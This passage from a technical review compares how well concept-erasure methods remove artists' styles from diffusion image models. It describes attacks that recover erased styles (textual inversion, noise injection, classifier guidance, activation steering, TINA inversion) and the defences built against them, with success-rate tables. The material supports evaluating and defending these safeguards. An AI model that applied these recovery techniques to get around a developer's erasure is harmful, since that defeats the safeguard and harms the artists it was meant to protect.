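The two accounts predict different substitutes for the erased concept. To compare them, the researchers edited models at increasing strengths and used CLIP to measure how far the pictures moved from the originals. With gradient ascent and task vectors, the pictures moved away steadily and often settled on one consistent substitute. With ESD, they changed abruptly and then varied a lot. Lu and colleagues show the same contrast for Van Gogh's style. These results are weak evidence for the classification, because guidance-based edits can produce consistent substitutes too. UCE, for example, would produce one by design if the developer redirected every name to "art".

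### Completing a partial picture

Two of the probes give the erased model part of a picture. In inpainting, the model fills in a blank square in the centre. The square covers only about a fifth of the picture, so a classifier can often recognise the object from the rest. That probably explains why recognition rates for all seven methods are between 62% and 69%, not far below the original model's 78%. CLIP scores for the square alone are more informative. They range from 22.7 for STEREO, a method that trains against adversarial inputs, to 26.9 for UCE, compared with 29.5 for the original.

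Inpainting results are even harder to interpret when the erased concept is a style. Lu and colleagues show that a model edited with a task vector can still fill in a recognisable *Starry Night*. But the visible part of the painting already contains the swirls, colours and brushwork, so a model that had never learned Van Gogh's style might be able to continue them.

In diffusion completion, the original model runs the first 5 or 10 of 50 steps and the erased model runs the rest. If the concept appears, the erased model can finish it once another model has started it. Early steps mostly settle the broad layout, so if the concept is a church, the original model may already have supplied the outline. Brushwork depends more on later steps, so the probe is somewhat more informative about styles. In the paper's example, Van Gogh's style returned in a UCE model after only five steps by the original.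 But UCE models often produce his style from ordinary prompts, so the example would be more persuasive with a stronger edit.

### A classifier as a guide

For the next probe, Lu and colleagues trained a small classifier to tell whether a noisy latent belongs to a picture of the erased concept. If $f(z_t,t)$ is the probability it gives, each step of generation shifts the latent in the direction that raises this probability:

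$$z_t\leftarrow z_t+s\,\sigma_t\,\nabla_{z_t}\log f(z_t,t).$$

Here $s$ sets the strength and $\sigma_t$ is the noise level. The gradient estimates $\nabla\log P(c\mid x)$, the term that guidance-based avoidance disturbs. ESD's derivation divides the probability of each picture by a power of $P(c\mid x)$, and the classifier multiplies it back in. If an edit has disturbed only the guidance, the classifier's gradient should restore the concept.

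The classifier has learned what the concept looks like, however, so recovering the concept doesn't show that all the information came from the erased model. The classifier can't produce the picture alone, because the model still has to turn the shifted latents into a coherent image.

### Results by method

The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept, in per cent. The figures for classifier guidance come from the Paper Notes website's summary of the published study, and the others come from the preprint. RECE repeatedly applies a formula like UCE's to embeddings that still bring the concept back.

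| Erasure method | Textual inversion | Added noise | Completion after 5 steps | Classifier guidance | Classifier and noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 71.2 | 21.9 | 42.7 | 45.6 | 75.6 |
| ESD-x | 65.9 | 30.7 | 37.8 | 47.8 | 73.3 |
| ESD-u | 31.8 | 27.7 | 32.5 | – | – |
| RECE | 58.2 | 13.0 | 36.5 | 33.3 | 36.7 |
| Task vector | 6.2 | 11.0 | 2.4 | 30.2 | 35.1 |
| STEREO | 6.3 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 5.8 | 20.3 |
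| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 3.7 | 4.1 |

The UCE and ESD-x models came close to the original model's 78% when classifier guidance and noise were combined, which fits the idea that those edits leave the underlying ability in place. Resistance to one probe doesn't reliably predict resistance to another. The task-vector model withstood textual inversion, but the classifier restored the concept in 30% of cases. For STEREO, the rate after completion rose from 3% to 21% when the original model did ten steps instead of five.

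Every probe in the table failed against gradient ascent. Lu and colleagues see the method as the clearest case of destruction-based removal, but the probes may also have failed because it damages unrelated concepts.

These rates, like the textual-inversion rates quoted earlier from this study, are best read as results for objects. The main text mentions a style classifier, but according to the appendix, the averages exclude styles, which were judged by CLIP similarity instead. The evidence for styles consists of sample pictures and CLIP scores averaged over all 13 concepts, ten of which are objects. The results may also understate what ESD can do, since Lu and colleagues trained it for 200 steps instead of the usual 1,000, at twice the learning rate.

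### How noise can succeed where a learned word fails

The noise probe keeps the original prompt and adds extra random noise while the model generates the picture. Let $a_t$ be the share of the clean latent's variance that remains at step $t$, and $\hat z_0$ the model's current estimate of that latent. Each step then computes

$$z_{t-1}=\sqrt{a_{t-1}}\,\hat z_0+\sqrt{\left|1-a_{t-1}-\kappa\sigma_t^2\right|}\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)+\kappa\,\sigma_t\,\epsilon,$$

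where $\epsilon$ is fresh noise, $\sigma_t$ sets its normal amount and $\kappa$ multiplies it. With $\kappa=0$, the prompt and the starting noise fully determine the picture. With $\kappa=1$, the formula describes an ordinary random sampler. Lu and colleagues tried six values from 1 to 1.85.

Suppose a developer has used ESD to erase churches. At each step, the word "church" now pushes the latent away from pictures of churches. Random noise from the probe can still move the latent to a point where the half-finished picture vaguely resembles a church, and the network may then sharpen that resemblance. Textual inversion has to work through the text input, where it needs a single vector that suits many pictures, every noise level and any starting noise. If the edit has damaged the route from text to image, or the optimiser gets stuck, the search for that vector can fail even though the other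 layers can still draw a church. In one of the paper's examples, the noise probe recovered a church where textual inversion and UnlearnDiffAtk had both failed.

Lu and colleagues support the probe with a proof sketch. They argue that random noise can carry the latent into regions the ordinary path never reaches, so the probability of producing the concept is greater than zero. But the sketch assumes that traces of the concept survive in those regions, which is what the probe is meant to test. Even if the probability is above zero, it could be far too small to matter.

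The number of attempts is a bigger problem. For each prompt, Lu and colleagues generated 24 pictures with different noise settings and used CLIP to select the one most similar to the erased concept. Ordinary randomness also accounts for much of the effect. In the UCE models, recognition rose from 4% with ordinary prompts to 18% with a standard random sampler and 22% with the noise probe. For ESD-u, it rose from 1% to 14% and 28%.

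In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave the noise probe only one attempt per prompt, and it recovered 9% of the objects and none of the styles. So the probe can find ways to recover erased concepts that textual inversion misses, but there is little evidence that it recovers artists' styles.

### Adding back weakened features

Shi and colleagues mainly worked on activations, the numbers that pass between the layers of the U-Net. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild these activations from a few features out of a large set. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something recognisable, such as fur or dotted paint.

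Their audit, SAE-Audit, has four steps:

1. The program runs the original and the erased model on pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, for example with "cat" replaced by "dog".
2. It selects three of the U-Net's 38 blocks in which the original model responds most to the concept, and trains a sparse autoencoder for each on the original's activations.
3. In each block, it picks ten features that respond reliably to the concept in the original model but more weakly in the erased one.
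4. While the erased model generates a picture, the program adds the original model's average response on these 30 features.

For an activation $h$, the last step amounts to

$$h'=h+\alpha\,\sigma\odot(W_d\,\pi),$$

where $\pi$ holds the original model's responses on the chosen features, $W_d$ translates features back into activations, $\sigma$ restores their scale and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The added vector is the same for every prompt, at every step and at every position in the picture. As a control, the researchers put the same values on randomly chosen features. They counted a concept as recovered if the audit beat this control by at least 20 percentage points and the difference was statistically significant.

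The audit recovered objects in 21 of 23 combinations of object and erasure method, but styles in only 5 of 19. The table shows the percentage of pictures in which a detector found the style. SDErasure is a newer method that edits cross-attention.

| Style | Original model | ESD-x | ESD-u | UCE | MACE | SDErasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 68 | 12 | 0 | 15 | – | – |
| Monet | 47 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
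| Seurat | 84 | 94 | 55 | 78 | 91 | 81 |
| Kirchner | 89 | 5 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 15 |

All five successes were for Seurat, who painted in small dots. Adding the same vector everywhere may suit a style whose texture is similar across the canvas. The detector may also have responded to dots in general, since its results depended on whether "pointillism" was available as a competing label. The rate for ESD-x was 94%, ten points above the original model's, which is another reason to doubt that the audit simply restored what the edit had suppressed.

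The failures for the other painters don't show that their styles are gone. When Shi and colleagues added the full average difference between activations with and without the concept, rather than only the part captured by 30 features, the success rate for styles rose from 24% to 37%. This denser vector brought back the brushwork of Van Gogh, Monet and Kirchner. A style may be spread over too many features for a small selection to capture.

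The exact rates are also uncertain. Shi and colleagues ran the audit with two ways of choosing the blocks. For each combination, the table shows the better result, which they selected using the same test pictures. When they fixed the settings in advance and generated new pictures of cats with a UCE model, the success rate was 15%, compared with 76% in the main results. They didn't repeat this check for styles.

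### Inverting a picture without text

*TINA*, from March 2026, is an attack that uses no prompt at all. An earlier paper, *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, by Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024), had also looked for starting noise from which an erased model would draw a given picture. If generation involves no random noise, each step is a fixed calculation that a program can try to run backwards. For an empty prompt, the reverse step is

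$$z_t=A_t\,z_{t-1}+B_t\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t),$$

where the noise schedule determines $A_t$ and $B_t$. The difficulty is that $z_t$ appears on both sides. The usual shortcut estimates the noise from $z_{t-1}$ instead, but the errors accumulate over 50 steps and the brushwork blurs. TINA starts from this estimate and refines it 25 times per step by minimising

$$\lVert A_t\,z_{t-1}+B_t\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)-z_t\rVert_2^2.$$

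The result is a starting noise pattern. The attack succeeds if the erased model, given this pattern and an empty prompt, generates an image that the classifier labels as the erased concept.

For Van Gogh's style, the target pictures came from the original model with 50 prompts. The table shows success rates in per cent.

| Erasure method | UnlearnDiffAtk | Concept Inversion | TINA |
|---|---|---|---|
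| ESD | 32 | 8 | 70 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 56 | 18 | 72 |
| Concept Ablation | 77 | 14 | 74 |
| MACE | 56 | 26 | 72 |
| SPM | 88 | 36 | 80 |
| RECE | 64 | 40 | 74 |
| AdvUnlearn | 2 | 44 | 70 |
| STEREO | 0 | 4 | 44 |

Concept Inversion had low rates in this test because the learned words mostly produced portraits of Van Gogh himself instead of other subjects in his style.

TINA's rates for the first seven methods differ by at most five pictures out of 50, even though the edits are very different. AdvUnlearn changes only the text encoder, so its U-Net is unchanged, yet TINA did no better on it than on ESD. Either ESD left what the U-Net had learned about Van Gogh almost intact, or the attack mainly measures how well a model can reconstruct any picture.

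The second explanation is hard to dismiss. On an ESD model with the tench, a type of fish, erased, TINA succeeded in 70% of cases, but in only 46% with fewer refinements. The erased model was the same in both runs, so the difference came from the precision of the search. Precision may also explain part of STEREO's result. TINA recovered the tench from a STEREO model in 72% of cases, but many of its failed Van Gogh pictures kept the composition and lost the brushwork. A painter's style depends on fine detail, which a rough reconstruction can lose while still showing a fish. *TINA* suggests instead that STEREO's training disturbed the model's internal representation of the style.

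The follow-up paper, *TINA+*, found that even a U-Net with random weights could reproduce the coarse structure of a target picture. As an extreme example of how this can happen, if a network always estimates the noise as zero, the reverse steps only shrink the picture's latent. Generation then enlarges it again, which recovers the picture even though the network has learned nothing.

Such a path has a telltale sign, because a shrunken latent contains much less energy (the sum of its squared values) than a properly noised one. For a latent with $D$ numbers, the expected energy at step $t$ is

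$$\mathbb{E}\lVert z_t\rVert_2^2=a_t\lVert z_0\rVert_2^2+(1-a_t)D.$$

*TINA+* penalises paths whose energy falls far below this value. It also adds random noise to the picture first, so that it can skip the earliest reverse steps, which are numerically fragile. These changes rule out the failure seen with the random network. But the energy is a single number, so a latent of 16,384 values can have the right energy and still encode much of the target picture.

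Rusanovsky and colleagues had used a similar check. They found that the starting noise that inversion recovered for pictures of erased concepts was as likely as the noise for ordinary pictures. This would be expected if the style survived, but inversion also works on real photographs, so a painting in a style that the model never learned might pass the same test.

### From recovery to storage

A probe that restores a style shows that the erased model can produce it with some help. Whether the style is still stored in the model depends on how much of it the probe supplied. TINA starts from the finished picture, the latent classifier was trained on examples of the concept, and SAE-Audit injects responses recorded from the original model. Shi and colleagues found that their vector could make the model generate a concept even when the prompt didn't mention it, and they leave open whether the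 model retained the concept or built it from the supplied information.

The supplied information doesn't explain everything, however. The later layers of the erased model must still be able to turn the Seurat vector into dots, since a vector of activations isn't a picture and random features almost never had the same effect. But a model also needs that ability to imitate Signac, and the developer probably never intended to remove it.

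This problem is worse for styles than for most objects, because painters share so many techniques. Lu and colleagues ask whether erasing Van Gogh's style should also erase Munch's, and leave the question open. If it shouldn't, the model has to keep many of the parts from which someone could reassemble Van Gogh's style. Whether his style is "stored" then becomes a question of degree, which depends on how short the instructions that bring it back can be. Fast relearning, which Liu and Zhang take as a sign that the ability survived, raises the same question of degree.

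By this measure, the noise probe would provide the best evidence, because choosing one of 24 pictures supplies less than five bits of information, far less than a learned word or TINA's starting noise can. But its measured successes are for objects. For styles, the strongest evidence so far comes from adversarial prompts, where three added tokens supply about 47 bits.

A simple control would make TINA's results much easier to interpret. Researchers could take paintings by an artist whom the original Stable Diffusion can't imitate and invert them through that unedited model. If people recognised the artist's style in the reconstructions about 70% of the time, TINA's similar rate for Van Gogh would be weak evidence that his style survived ESD's edit. If they recognised it much less often, that evidence would be considerably stronger.

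## Erasure methods trained to withstand attack

A developer can attack an erased model before anyone else does. If some input still produces the style, the developer erases that input too and attacks the model again. Most methods that aim for robustness repeat this loop in some form. They look for weights $\theta$ that leave even the best attack with little chance of success:

$$\min_\theta\,\max_{c'}\,P_\theta(\text{style}\mid c').$$

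No search can cover every input $c'$. The methods differ mainly in where they search and how they use what they find.

### RECE: repeating a closed-form edit

The simplest version needs no training. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, built their method, RECE, on UCE's formula. It works as follows:

1. The program edits the key and value matrices with UCE.
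2. It calculates the vector $c'$ that comes closest to restoring the old output for the name's embedding, $c$, in all the edited matrices at once.
3. It applies UCE's formula again, this time to erase $c'$.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds.

The second step is another least-squares problem:

$$\min_{c'}\ \sum_i\lVert W_i^{\text{new}}c'-W_i^{\text{old}}c\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert c'\rVert_2^2,$$

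where $i$ runs over the matrices. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$c'=\Big(\lambda I+\sum_i W_i^{\text{new}\,T}W_i^{\text{new}}\Big)^{-1}\Big(\sum_i W_i^{\text{new}\,T}W_i^{\text{old}}\Big)c.$$

If $\lambda$ is 0 and UCE's edit is invertible, $c'$ is exactly the vector $A^{-1}a$ from the section on UCE, which restores the artist's old keys and values in every layer. RECE therefore directly calculates the vector that Concept Inversion has to search for.

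The penalty $\lambda$ limits damage to other concepts by favoring short vectors. Gong and colleagues argue that erasing a short vector disturbs other concepts less than erasing a long one, since erasing a vector of length zero changes nothing. They use one round and $\lambda=0.001$ for styles. For explicit images they use three rounds, because later vectors no longer produced the concept and erasing them would only have damaged the model.

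A second edit leaves the same weakness because it multiplies the matrices by another factor that is usually invertible, so some new vector restores the old output. In the two-dimensional example, the vector that restores the artist's style moves from (−1/3, 4/3) to about (−0.93, 1.93). The new vector is longer, so typed text may not be able to produce it, but an attacker who can supply vectors directly can still use it.

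For artists' styles, Gong and colleagues used LPIPS to compare pictures from before and after the edit. The table shows the change in pictures for the erased artist, then for other artists.

| Method | Van Gogh erased | Kelly McKernan erased |
|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | 0.40 / 0.26 | 0.37 / 0.21 |
| Concept Ablation | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.22 / 0.17 |
| UCE | 0.25 / 0.05 | 0.25 / 0.03 |
| RECE | 0.31 / 0.08 | 0.29 / 0.04 |

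The extra round changed the erased artists' pictures more than UCE did and added little damage to other artists' pictures. The whole edit took 3.4 seconds, compared with 1.2 for UCE. These are good results for ordinary prompts, although LPIPS can't show whether the change was in the style.

There is less evidence on how RECE withstands attacks. Gong and colleagues report attack success rates only for explicit images, and for Van Gogh's style they show only sample pictures. In the *TINA* tests described earlier, UnlearnDiffAtk recovered his style twice as often from RECE as from ESD. RECE's one extra round seems too little to make a UCE edit as robust as ESD, which has no defence against attacks.

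### AdvUnlearn: attacking at every training step

*Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces AdvUnlearn, which runs the attack inside the training loop. At each of 1,000 steps, the program puts a random vector in front of the artist's name and adjusts it 30 times to bring the style back. It uses P4D's objective, but the vector doesn't have to match a real token. The program then takes one ESD step to erase the combined prompt, $c_{\text{adv}}$.

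Combining ESD with such attacks noticeably damaged image quality in tests on explicit images, so the researchers added a second term to the loss:

$$L=L_{\text{ESD}}(c_{\text{adv}})+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_r,t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c_r,t)\rVert_2^2\right].$$

Here $\theta^*$ stands for the original weights and $c_r$ for a prompt whose result should stay the same. These prompts come from a list of 243, all of the form "a photo of [object]". A language model first removes any that relate to the erased concept.

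AdvUnlearn's other major change is to train the text encoder instead of the U-Net. The researchers chose this after tests on explicit images, where training the U-Net gave much less robustness. For styles, they found that training only the encoder's first layer was enough.

UnlearnDiffAtk recovered Van Gogh's style from the model trained to withstand attack in 2% of cases, compared with 36% for the model erased with ESD. The trained model's FID on everyday captions was 16.96, close to the original model's 16.70 and better than ESD's 18.71. But Concept Inversion, which has a larger search space, succeeded in 28% of cases.

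Each step of the loop took 79 seconds on one workstation GPU in the test on explicit images, or about 22 hours for 1,000 steps. A faster version, which adjusts the vector only once per step, would finish in under three and a half hours, but it was less robust.

### STEREO: searching first, erasing once

In *STEREO*, Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues (2024) argue that AdvUnlearn, RECE and a similar method, RACE, search too small a part of the embedding space. In their examples, which include an artist's style, Concept Inversion succeeds against such methods.

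STEREO separates the search for words that recover an erased concept from the final erasure. In the first stage, it erases the concept, uses textual inversion to learn a word that brings it back, erases that word too, and repeats the process for several rounds. The original model generates the pictures used for textual inversion. Repeated erasure makes the model robust but badly damages it, so STEREO discards the damaged model and keeps only the learned words.

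The second stage starts again from the original model and erases the artist's name and all the learned words in a single round of fine-tuning. Its target follows the formula for combining concepts:

$$\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t)+\sum_j\eta_j\left[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,p_j,t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t)\right].$$

The weights $\eta_j$ are negative for the learned words and positive for anchor concepts, which the model should keep. ESD uses only a negative term. Srivatsan and colleagues found that using only negative terms damaged other images, and using only positive terms left the model easier to attack.

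### AEGIS: choosing what to steer away from

ESD uses the artist's name to set the direction that training steers away from. *AEGIS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single name may represent a concept poorly, because related wording can lie some distance from it. Its evidence comes from synonyms for nudity, but the same could apply to a painter's name and the titles of his paintings.

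AEGIS therefore learns two vectors during training. The first, as in AdvUnlearn, is an adversarial prompt whose effect the model must unlearn. The second replaces the artist's name in ESD's target. AEGIS adjusts this second vector so that the original model's prediction for it stays close to both the original model's and the partly erased model's predictions for the name. Li and colleagues interpret the resulting vector as the centre of the concept.

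AEGIS also limits how far the weights move, without needing a list of prompts to preserve. Write $g_e$ for the gradient of the erasure loss and $g_r=\theta-\theta^*$ for the change in the weights so far. If the next erasure step would take the weights further from the original, AEGIS replaces $g_e$ with

$$\hat g=g_e-\omega\,\frac{\langle g_e,g_r\rangle}{\lVert g_r\rVert_2^2}\,g_r.$$

When $\omega=1$, the correction removes the outward part of the step and keeps only the part perpendicular to the earlier change. The factor $\omega$ starts at 0, so erasure takes priority early in training.

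The table shows the results for Van Gogh on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with success rates in per cent.

| Model | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | Ring-A-Bell | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 100 | 100 | 16.70 | 31.1 |
| ESD | 62 | 36 | 42 | 18.71 | 29.0 |
| AdvUnlearn (U-Net) | 58 | 38 | 30 | 19.42 | 28.8 |
| STEREO | 48 | 30 | 24 | 20.42 | 28.1 |
| AEGIS | 36 | 12 | 10 | 17.25 | 31.0 |

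AEGIS was the most robust method and also stayed closest to the original model in image quality, so robustness and image quality don't always conflict. P4D still recovered the style in more than a third of cases. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the three attacks' success rates against AEGIS rose to 40%, 28% and 22%. Li and colleagues tested each part of the method separately only on explicit images, so it isn't clear which part helps with styles. All three attacks use ordinary text, so Concept Inversion remains untested.

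The comparison is also unfair to AdvUnlearn because Li and colleagues applied every method to the U-Net, whereas AdvUnlearn's developers recommend training the text encoder. This difference explains why UnlearnDiffAtk reached 38% in this comparison but only 2% in the original paper.

### VisualErase: retraining the model without a prompt

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) drop the search for adversarial inputs in *VisualErase*. After creating TINA and TINA+, they concluded that robust erasure must also change what the model draws without a prompt.

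They began with 100 pictures in Van Gogh's style and made ten realistic versions of each, using edge and depth maps to keep the scene and layout. Let $z_{\text{src}}$ be the latent of a Van Gogh picture and $z_{\text{ref}}$ the latent of a realistic version. The program adds noise $\epsilon$ to the first, with $a_t$ again the share of the clean latent's variance that remains:

$$z_t=\sqrt{a_t}\,z_{\text{src}}+\sqrt{1-a_t}\,\epsilon.$$

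It then works out which noise estimate would make the realistic version the result of denoising:

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}}=\frac{z_t-\sqrt{a_t}\,z_{\text{ref}}}{\sqrt{1-a_t}}=\epsilon+\sqrt{\frac{a_t}{1-a_t}}\,(z_{\text{src}}-z_{\text{ref}}).$$

The target is the real noise plus a multiple of the difference between the two pictures. In effect, the model learns to treat Van Gogh's style as noise and remove it.

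Training applies this target with both the picture's prompt and an empty prompt, whereas ESD's training leaves out the empty prompt. A third loss term keeps the model's predictions for the realistic pictures close to the original model's.

Xiang and colleagues tested these parts on Van Gogh. With only the picture's prompt, TINA+ recovered the style in 66% of cases. With only the empty prompt, the rate fell to 2%, but FID rose to 25.3 from the original model's 14.0. Using both prompts reduced the rate to zero at an FID of 22.0, and adding the third term lowered FID to 14.7. When only the cross-attention keys and values were trained, the matrices that UCE and RECE edit, TINA+ succeeded in 46% of cases. The final version trains all the self-attention and cross-attention layers.

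### What robustness costs

Xiang and colleagues' main comparison covers both attack success and general image quality. The table shows part of it, with attack success rates for Van Gogh in per cent and quality scores for 30,000 everyday captions.

| Model | No attack | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | Concept Inversion | TINA+ | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76 | 94 | 96 | 60 | 76 | 14.0 | 26.6 |
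| ESD | 2 | 30 | 32 | 8 | 60 | 14.5 | 25.9 |
| RECE | 18 | 62 | 64 | 40 | 72 | 13.8 | 26.6 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0 | 0 | 2 | 44 | 68 | 14.1 | 26.2 |
| STEREO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 46 | 15.8 | 26.0 |
| VisualErase | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14.7 | 26.5 |

By these measures, robustness reduces quality only slightly. STEREO has the worst FID, only 1.8 points above the original model's, and AdvUnlearn scores better than ESD on both quality measures. The loss seems larger in the *AEGIS* tests, where STEREO raised FID by 3.7 points.

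AdvUnlearn's robustness comes with damage to styles similar to the erased one, which is the damage that matters most to other artists. In Amara and colleagues' test of painters similar to the erased one, AdvUnlearn did more damage than ESD. This damage hardly appears in FID measured on everyday captions, because those captions describe the kind of object photographs that AdvUnlearn's training explicitly preserves.

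*Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about newer methods, including STEREO. The researchers erased Van Gogh, Picasso, Monet and Jackson Pollock and checked the effect on 50 other styles. Existing methods could preserve everyday images but had trouble preserving closely related styles and people. The researchers attribute this more to the erasure step than to the search for attacks, and suggest replacing STEREO's second stage with their own method. Their method stops pushing the output for the artist's name once it has moved far enough, and penalises the edit if that output loses too much of its similarity to a general concept. They tested the method's resistance to attack only on explicit images.

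VisualErase could have the same problem. Its training teaches the model to turn Van Gogh's brushwork into realistic detail even without a prompt, and other painters use similar brushwork. FID and CLIP scores on everyday captions would hardly change if the model also lost Gauguin's or Munch's style.

### Defences and the attacks their developers chose

A low attack success rate is the strongest evidence of robustness when the attack differs from anything the defence trained against. STEREO's first stage uses textual inversion, so testing it with Concept Inversion nearly repeats its training. *BARRIER* (2026), which tests robustness only on explicit images, says the low rates of AdvUnlearn and STEREO are "expected from methods optimized directly against these attacks". AdvUnlearn's developers tested it with UnlearnDiffAtk because training hadn't used that attack. But some of them had also created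 UnlearnDiffAtk, and both the attack and the training search for a prefix to add to the prompt.

The same concern applies to VisualErase, although its training uses no attacks. It trains the model on noisy Van Gogh pictures with an empty prompt, which changes the predictions that TINA+ relies on.

TINA+ failed in all 50 attempts against VisualErase, even though VisualErase still draws everyday scenes well. This suggests that text-free inversion can't reproduce any picture with any working model, which makes the high rates for other methods somewhat better evidence that they left the style recoverable. VisualErase may still be vulnerable, since zero successes in 50 attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%, and only its developers have reported attacks on it so far.

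STEREO (2024) withstood the prompt attacks in this table, but in 2026 TINA+ recovered Van Gogh's style from it in 46% of cases. AdvUnlearn was vulnerable to Concept Inversion, an attack published the year before it, which succeeded in 28% of cases in a test by AdvUnlearn's developers and 44% in one by Xiang and colleagues. *SuMa* (2025), whose example was a garbage truck rather than a style, also found AdvUnlearn and RACE vulnerable to Concept Inversion, while STEREO resisted it but produced lower-quality images.

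STEREO scored 4% under Concept Inversion and ESD scored 8% in the same test, a difference of only two pictures. Lu and colleagues' textual-inversion results for objects are better evidence of STEREO's advantage.

The papers also disagree about STEREO's resistance to attacks that use ordinary text. P4D, UnlearnDiffAtk and Ring-A-Bell all scored zero in tests by Xiang and colleagues, but 48%, 30% and 24% in the *AEGIS* tests. Unlike AdvUnlearn, STEREO normally edits the U-Net, so the choice of component can't explain the gap. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* found adversarially trained methods, including STEREO, more robust than others for styles, but it also found that concepts erased with STEREO can return under Ring-A-Bell. A developer would need to repeat these attacks on their own model before relying on any of the figures.

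Defenders can reply that an edit a determined attacker can defeat may still be useful if it makes imitation slow or difficult enough that most people give up. Zhang and colleagues present AdvUnlearn partly as a way to make accidental copyright violations less likely, which doesn't require perfect security. Chatthee and colleagues, again testing explicit images, report how long attacks take as well as how often they succeed.

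That argument is strongest for attacks like UnlearnDiffAtk, which need a new attack for every picture. It is weaker for a learned word, because one person can train the word and share it, and everyone else can use it without training anything themselves.

Fine-tuning weakens the argument further. None of the attacks in the *AEGIS* and *VisualErase* tests changes the model's weights, and AdvUnlearn's good result in the earlier LoRA test depended on the attacker leaving its text encoder in place. Methods such as ResAlign and SHACE address fine-tuning, but mainly when it undoes the erasure by accident. To show that a defence makes attacks harder, researchers would have to measure the time and computing power that the easiest successful attack needs with and without the defence, including attacks that retrain the model.

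## Erasing styles from newer transformer models such as FLUX

Nearly all the results so far come from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022. Newer open models, including Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX and Z-Image, work differently. *GEM*, a 2026 paper, notes that erasure research has struggled to keep up with them. Researchers have adapted ESD to FLUX with some success, but UCE mostly fails on it.

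### From a U-Net to a transformer

FLUX.1-dev has 12 billion parameters, about 14 times as many as the U-Net in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Its transformer, the type of network behind language models, treats small patches of the latent as tokens, like words in a sentence. It predicts velocities instead of noise, which matters little for erasure.

The bigger change is in how the prompt affects the picture. FLUX has no separate cross-attention layers. Its first 19 blocks, called dual-stream blocks, use separate matrices to compute queries and keys for text tokens and image tokens. They then run attention over all the tokens together:

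$$\text{weights}=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\begin{pmatrix}Q_{\text{text}}\\Q_{\text{image}}\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}K_{\text{text}}\\K_{\text{image}}\end{pmatrix}^{T}\right).$$

The next 38 blocks, called single-stream blocks, use the same matrices for both kinds of token. Because text tokens also have queries, they take in information from the partly denoised image. The vector for "Van Gogh" therefore changes from block to block and from step to step. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, by contrast, every cross-attention layer receives the same text embedding at every step.

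FLUX's main text encoder is T5, which learned from text alone, whereas Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses CLIP. In *Erased, But Not Forgotten*, Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2025) compared the embeddings of prompts with and without an explicit concept, then looked for the vocabulary words closest to the average difference. They found synonyms with CLIP, but unrelated words such as "matter" and "taking" with T5. They conclude that T5's embeddings reflect whole sentences more than individual words. FLUX also uses CLIP, but only for a short summary of the prompt, which adjusts the model's blocks separately from T5's output.

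### What carries over from ESD and UCE

ESD's training target still works, but the choice between ESD-x and ESD-u has no direct equivalent, since FLUX has no cross-attention layers to train or leave out. For their tests, Jiang and colleagues trained the queries and keys in the dual-stream blocks, because training the values was numerically unstable. This version of ESD leaves the value matrices unchanged, so it acts mainly by diverting attention away from the artist's name.

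Jiang and colleagues found that attention to the erased word faded as generation went on, with every erasure method whose attention they examined on FLUX. This fading resembles the input filtering that Pham and colleagues suspected in Stable Diffusion, and it suggests that an attacker could restore the style by restoring the attention.

UCE has a more basic problem, because its formula requires the exact vector that each matrix will receive for the artist's name. In FLUX, only the first block receives a text vector that depends on the prompt alone, so an edit that redirects one fixed vector may miss the vectors that reach later blocks. Jiang and colleagues left UCE out of their comparison because it severely distorted FLUX's pictures.

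### EraseAnything

Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *EraseAnything*, presented the first erasure method designed for models of this kind. It trains a LoRA on the query and key matrices for text tokens in the dual-stream blocks. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) describes the training as an alternation between two levels:

1. The lower level erases the concept. It uses ESD's loss with velocities and adds a penalty on attention to the tokens of the artist's name.
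2. The upper level protects everything else. One loss preserves image quality on fixed prompts. Another pushes the attention features for the name away from those of a synonym and towards those of unrelated concepts.

The program also shuffles the prompt's words during erasure so that the LoRA doesn't learn to suppress a fixed position in the sentence. Shuffling does little harm because FLUX is largely insensitive to word order. When Jiang and colleagues gave it the prompt "driving highway A car red mountain on a beautiful", it still generated a red car on a mountain highway.

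A language model chooses the unrelated concepts. *EraseAnything++* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the successor to EraseAnything, explains that the usual similarity measures work less well with T5's sentence-level embeddings.

On ordinary prompts, EraseAnything suppresses artists' styles about as well as the adapted ESD does. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, a WikiArt style classifier never ranked Van Gogh or Picasso first for pictures from either model. It placed Van Gogh in its top three for 2% of pictures from each model, and Picasso for 14% after EraseAnything and 10% after ESD. EraseAnything's extra losses may protect other styles better, but these tests didn't measure that.

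### Z-Erase

Z-Image Turbo and HunyuanImage-3.0 use only single-stream blocks, so the same matrices process both the prompt and the picture. In *Z-Erase*, Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning these matrices with ESD or EraseAnything made the model produce noise, even when they trained only one layer.

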